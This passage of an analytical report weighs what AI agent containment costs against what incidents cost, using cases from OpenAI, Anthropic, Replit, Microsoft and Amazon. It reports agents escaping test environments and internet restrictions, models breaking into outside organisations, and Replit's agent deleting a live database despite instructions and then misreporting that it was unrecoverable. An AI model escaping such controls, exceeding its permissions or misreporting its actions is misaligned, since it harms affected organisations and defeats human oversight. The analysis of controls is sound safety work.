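People can misjudge speed as well. DORA cites an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which AI tools slowed developers by 19% while the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient. The tools have since improved a great deal, but self-reports of speed can still be wrong. A team that says containment slows it down could misjudge the effect just as badly, by overestimating or underestimating it.

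### Applying this to agent products

Automatic checks of the agent's sandbox are probably the most useful idea for a company that builds agents. When an engineer adds the calendar connection from the earlier example, the continuous-integration system could start the agent in its sandbox and have it try to contact an unlisted server and read a file outside the permitted folder. If either attempt worked, the system would reject the change. The engineer would find out within minutes and could fix the problem while they still remembered the code well.

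Often, a security group reviews new connections in a meeting instead. If the meeting is weekly, a finished connection waits two and a half working days on average, even if the review takes only an hour. A team that ships 28 features a quarter finishes about two a week, so if every feature needed the review, roughly one would be waiting at any time. The engineers can work on something else in the meantime, so the number of features per quarter would hardly fall. But users would get each feature later, and measurements of lead time would include the delay.

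An automatic check covers only the failures that someone thought to test. It would not have caught the leak from Cowork, in which files left through Anthropic's own service, because that destination was on the allowlist. A person still has to work out what else the agent could do with access to the calendar service, and decide whether it should have that access. That decision is the part of containment least like the practices in DORA's surveys, so there is little reason to expect the surveys' positive result to apply to it.

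An agent company could get better evidence from its own records. If it introduces a control in steps, it can choose at random which teams get it first, then compare the change in their output with the change among teams still waiting. Random selection mostly prevents well-run teams from skewing the comparison. The company would also have to record features that teams dropped or never started because of the control, since lead time would not include features ruled out before anyone wrote code.

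## What weak containment costs later

If serious accidents are rare, most companies that skip containment keep the time they saved. But if accidents or attacks often force engineers to build the limits later in a hurry, skipping containment only postpones the delay to feature development, and may lengthen it. The best-documented case is OpenAI's in 2026.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each remaining type of job before letting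 it resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the statement on August 18. Many jobs involving Astra, a model it had not yet released, had to wait until engineers moved them to stricter environments. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

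The company also extended its automated monitoring, which alerts staff to signs of unauthorised activity. It estimated that this added about 20% to the computing used by the monitored work. If computing capacity is fixed, a 20% overhead reduces the work done by about 17% (1 / 1.2 ≈ 0.83). If only half of the work needed monitoring, the total would fall by about 9%.

A second pause followed within weeks, after an agent in training got past the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet on September 20. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Training restarted on October 1, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, so the pause lasted at most 11 days. OpenAI decided not to resume the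 affected run. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (2026) reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* that the company would start a new one, which means it also lost some of the computing already done.

By September, OpenAI was noticing problems sooner. In the spring, its staff had missed the models' misbehaviour for weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In September, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer received it three minutes later. Early detection did not prevent the pause, because OpenAI's safety argument for the training had assumed that the model could not reach the internet.

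After July, OpenAI tightened its network in steps, removing many of the connections a model might use to reach the internet but keeping some for measurement, logging and authentication. When it later had AI agents attack these services, the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Anthropic had learned much the same from Cowork's approved-destination incident. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and had to build an offline copy of web material for them to practise on.

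### Which costs came from acting late

Some of these costs come with strict containment whenever a company adopts it. Others arose because OpenAI adopted it after the work had begun. OpenAI does not separate the two, so the last column of this table is this report's judgement.

| Cost | Published size | Would earlier containment have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wider monitoring | About 20% of the computing monitored | No, the cost would have started sooner |
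| Building stricter environments | "Substantial engineering work", with no hours given | Mostly no |
| Moving existing jobs into them | A "significant number" of jobs paused | Mostly yes, since new jobs could have started there |
| First pause | Two weeks | Perhaps in part |
| Holding back the largest run | Duration not given | Perhaps in part |
| Second pause | Up to 11 days | Probably, if testing had found the gap first |
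| Abandoned training run | Not published | Probably |

The entries for the first pause and the largest run are uncertain because OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). It had also found that Astra might be capable of very serious cyberattacks, and its safety policy required a pause in that case. It held the largest run partly to gather more evidence that its models behave as intended, and better isolation would not have provided that evidence. Still, if the research environments had already met the new standard in August, the pause could probably have been shorter.

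People who think strict limits slow development can point to the monitoring, which will use computing power for as long as it continues. They can also cite OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which acknowledges that the new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Containment accounts for only part of that slowdown, because the requirements also include formal safety arguments and evidence about a model's behaviour.

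People who favour early containment can answer that the work became urgent because it hadn't been done earlier. OpenAI had greatly sped up its vetting of new models in the preceding years, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. It often ran several evaluations at once, which produced more data than employees could keep up with. The company then had to fix its environments while hundreds of researchers presumably wanted to use them.

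Both arguments are sound, but they concern different losses, and it is not obvious which is larger. The two pauses add up to at most 25 days. If monitoring reduces total work by 9%, that is equivalent to losing almost five weeks a year. So on speed alone, OpenAI may have gained about as much by going without full monitoring for a year as it later lost to the pauses. This very rough comparison leaves out the held-back run, the abandoned run and the engineers' time, all of which would make acting late look worse. It also leaves out the harm to other organisations, which a company should consider when it decides what to build, even if it excludes that harm when measuring its own speed.

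### Research delays and product features

OpenAI's pauses affected systems for training and testing models, but their effect on its agent products is much harder to see. ChatGPT and its public developer service kept running during the September pause, according to 北京商报. GPT-6 Astra had launched by September 11 (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*), less than four weeks after OpenAI announced its first pause. The model may have launched later than planned, but OpenAI has not published the original date.

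A delayed model can hold up product features that need its abilities. For example, a feature that relies on an agent to complete a long accounting task may have to wait for the next model, while a new calendar connection or folder setting can usually ship with the current one. OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes that decision to researchers' concerns about the model's unauthorised behaviour, so the problem was mainly with the model rather than the systems around it.

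OpenAI said in a late November post that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It gave no figure. OpenAI also called for shared industry standards and said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals met comparable standards. It therefore has some reason to emphasise how much its own caution sets it back.

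### Anthropic's planned delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company wanted time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, meaning how well they behave as people intend. It set up highly restricted computing clusters and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. It had already fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

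Anthropic's planned delay was six weeks, or 42 days, compared with at most 25 days for OpenAI's two pauses. Amodei called it a substantial delay in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Planning helped mainly because Anthropic had not yet started the training run, so it had nothing to interrupt or throw away. It could also reassign people in advance instead of calling them away from half-finished work.

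Anthropic planned one delay in advance, but it also paused work in reaction to incidents, as OpenAI did. In August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July. The planned delay was therefore Anthropic's second stop of the year. No single incident caused that delay, but the summer's incidents probably influenced how much security Anthropic thought it needed.

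Anthropic's response to those incidents may also have taken time from its products. 北京商报 reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, but does not say for how long or what they had been building. If they stayed for four weeks, that would be 600 engineer-weeks, fifteen times the loss assumed for a serious incident in the earlier features-per-quarter model. Anthropic continued to release models during the autumn, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, although it has since paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei wrote that the setbacks had led to "costly delays".

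Amodei also said Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi partly agrees, but argues that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. Anthropic has not published a list of features it released late.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software for people who may not know how to program. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app when the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. Lemkin had told it not to make any changes. The agent then incorrectly reported that the data could not be restored.

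The agent could do this because it was working on the same database as the finished app. Software teams normally keep test data separate from live data so a mistake during development can't destroy anything important. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He said the team had worked over the weekend and started rolling out automatic separation of test and live databases.

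Replit built the first version of the missing limit in days. Finishing the rollout must have taken longer, and Masad did not say how many engineers worked on it or what other work they put aside. But the company released the next major version of its agent, Agent 3, on September 10, less than eight weeks after the deletion. Any delay the incident caused to that release was too small to see from outside the company.

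Replit's case supports incremental containment in one respect, because the company quickly added a simple limit to a product already in use. But the limit would also have taken little work to build beforehand, and an engineer who asked in June for a few days to build it would have had a strong argument. Much of the harm from not having it fell on Lemkin, who lost work and spent time on recovery, and a measure of Replit's shipping speed would include none of that.

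### Microsoft's delay of Recall

Recall is a Windows feature that regularly saves screenshots so that users can search for something they saw earlier. It is not an agent, but it raises similar questions about how much private data a product should be able to access and what else can reach that data. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 and planned to release a preview on June 18 with a new line of computers.

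Security researchers who examined early versions of Recall found that it stored its searchable text in a database that other programs running under the user's account could read. Malicious software could have copied a record of nearly everything the user had done. On June 7, Microsoft said it would leave Recall off unless users turned it on, add encryption, and require users to confirm their identity. A week later, it withdrew the feature from the June launch.

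Microsoft then redesigned Recall so that its sensitive processing took place in an enclave, a protected area of memory that the rest of Windows cannot read. Volunteer testers received the feature on November 22, 2024, and Microsoft began its general release on April 25, 2025, just over ten months after the original date.

This is the clearest product delay of the three cases, because Microsoft had named a date and then missed it. But Microsoft would have needed some of those ten months to build the protections anyway, and it also used the time to improve other parts of the feature, such as the filter that keeps passwords and card numbers out of the saved pictures. Acting late therefore added less than ten months, perhaps much less. Waiting until after the announcement mostly made the work public and brought Microsoft a lot of criticism.

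The new computers went on sale on time without Recall. Poor containment severely delayed that one feature but did not delay most of the product, a pattern that a company-wide count of releases would not show.

### Amazon's restrictions

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that a service of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had failed for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent had decided to delete an environment and recreate it. Amazon blamed human error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than intended, and described the affected area as small. It added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

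Broad permissions are a containment failure, no matter who is to blame for them. If the agent had lacked permission to delete a live environment, its bad decision would have produced only an error message.

In March, after several failures of Amazon's shopping website, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Business Insider described a 90-day period of stricter controls on several hundred critical systems. Amazon disputed the emphasis on AI. It said that only one of the incidents under review had involved AI tools, and that AI-written code had caused none of them.

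The measurable loss was 13 hours of service in December. Nobody has published how much the new approvals slowed Amazon's engineers during the 90-day restrictions. The slowdown could still be large, because senior reviewers are scarce and AI tools had already increased the amount of code waiting for review. Limiting what the agent can delete wouldn't take up the reviewers' time, but it also wouldn't stop faulty code that an engineer was allowed to release.

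### Products that lost little or nothing

Replit, Microsoft and Amazon are examples because their problems became public. Products with weak containment and no incidents rarely make the news, so a list of incidents makes weak containment look more damaging than it is on average.

Suppose 100 companies release agents with weak containment. Ten have a serious incident, and four of those incidents become public. The four companies with public incidents lose ten weeks each, and the other six lose one week each. The average loss across all 100 companies is less than half a week, though someone who read only about the public incidents would expect to lose ten weeks. If good containment would have delayed each company by two weeks, skipping it was faster for most of them and on average. The average changes in favor of containment only if one of the incidents is catastrophic. In this invented example,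 a single company would have to lose about three more years to cancel the time saved by the whole group.

Several real products seem to be among the majority that avoid a long interruption to feature development. Anthropic and Cursor have not described any emergency that stopped feature development before they added their sandboxes. OpenClaw had almost no containment. Developers spent time fixing security flaws in these products, but no published record shows a long interruption.

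Even a serious incident doesn't always lead to a pause. Meta disclosed on August 5, 2026, that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. When Nolan reported Anthropic's pause four weeks later, Anthropic was the second leading AI company to have revealed one, after OpenAI, so Meta had not announced a pause by then. A PYMNTS headline that August, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, presented Meta as speeding up. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but the public did not learn of this until September. Much of the delay after an incident therefore depends on how the company decides to respond. A careful company may lose more time than a careless one after the same event, so time lost is a poor measure of how serious the event was.

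Some of the apparent luck may also be temporary. Attackers have more reason to study a product once it has many users, and a more capable model can find gaps that its predecessor missed. OpenAI's research environments presumably seemed adequate for years before 2026.

### Whether anyone can estimate an incident rate

To compare the time that containment takes with the time it saves, a company needs to know how often serious incidents happen without it. Anthropic has published one of the few incident counts that can be converted into a rate. It reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three outside organisations. If each case came from a single run, the rate is about one in 47,000 runs. With only three cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about one in 16,000 to one in 230,000.

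That range assumes that the runs are independent, but many share a test environment, so one gap can expose all the runs in it. It might be better to divide by the number of separately configured environments, which could be a few dozen. The same number of break-ins would then give a rate thousands of times higher. The runs were also cybersecurity tests, in which the model was trying to break into systems. An agent asked to fix a tax calculation is not given that goal.

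The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how hard it looks for them. In July, the public knew of one organisation that OpenAI's models had entered. By late October, after a wide review, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Many of those cases may have been minor, but a company that had not done the review would have reported far fewer. Two of the organisations that Claude entered noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, according to 北京商报.

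Estimates of the time lost to incidents depend just as much on how an incident is defined. Most respondents in the Harness survey had experienced an agent-related security incident, but almost none of those incidents can have been as large as the Hugging Face case. Multiplying the survey's incident rate by the weeks lost in a major emergency would overstate the expected delay, because the rate also includes incidents as minor as a leaked test password.

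A company could try to learn its rate of serious incidents from its own history, but one product provides too little data. If the chance of an incident is 20% a quarter, a product still has a 41% chance of getting through a year without one. At 5% a quarter, that chance is 81%. A clean year is about twice as likely at the lower risk, so a manager can't tell from one clean year which risk the product faces.

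Many companies could do better by pooling their records. To distinguish a 20% risk from a 5% risk with reasonable confidence, researchers would need about 75 quarters of records from products with weak containment and as many from products with strong containment, or roughly 19 products in each group for a year. Enough agent products probably exist, but the companies would have to report every serious incident by a common definition, including those that no outsider noticed, and the engineering time each one took. Until they do, a company can estimate fairly well how much engineering time its own containment takes, but it has to guess most of what containment saves.
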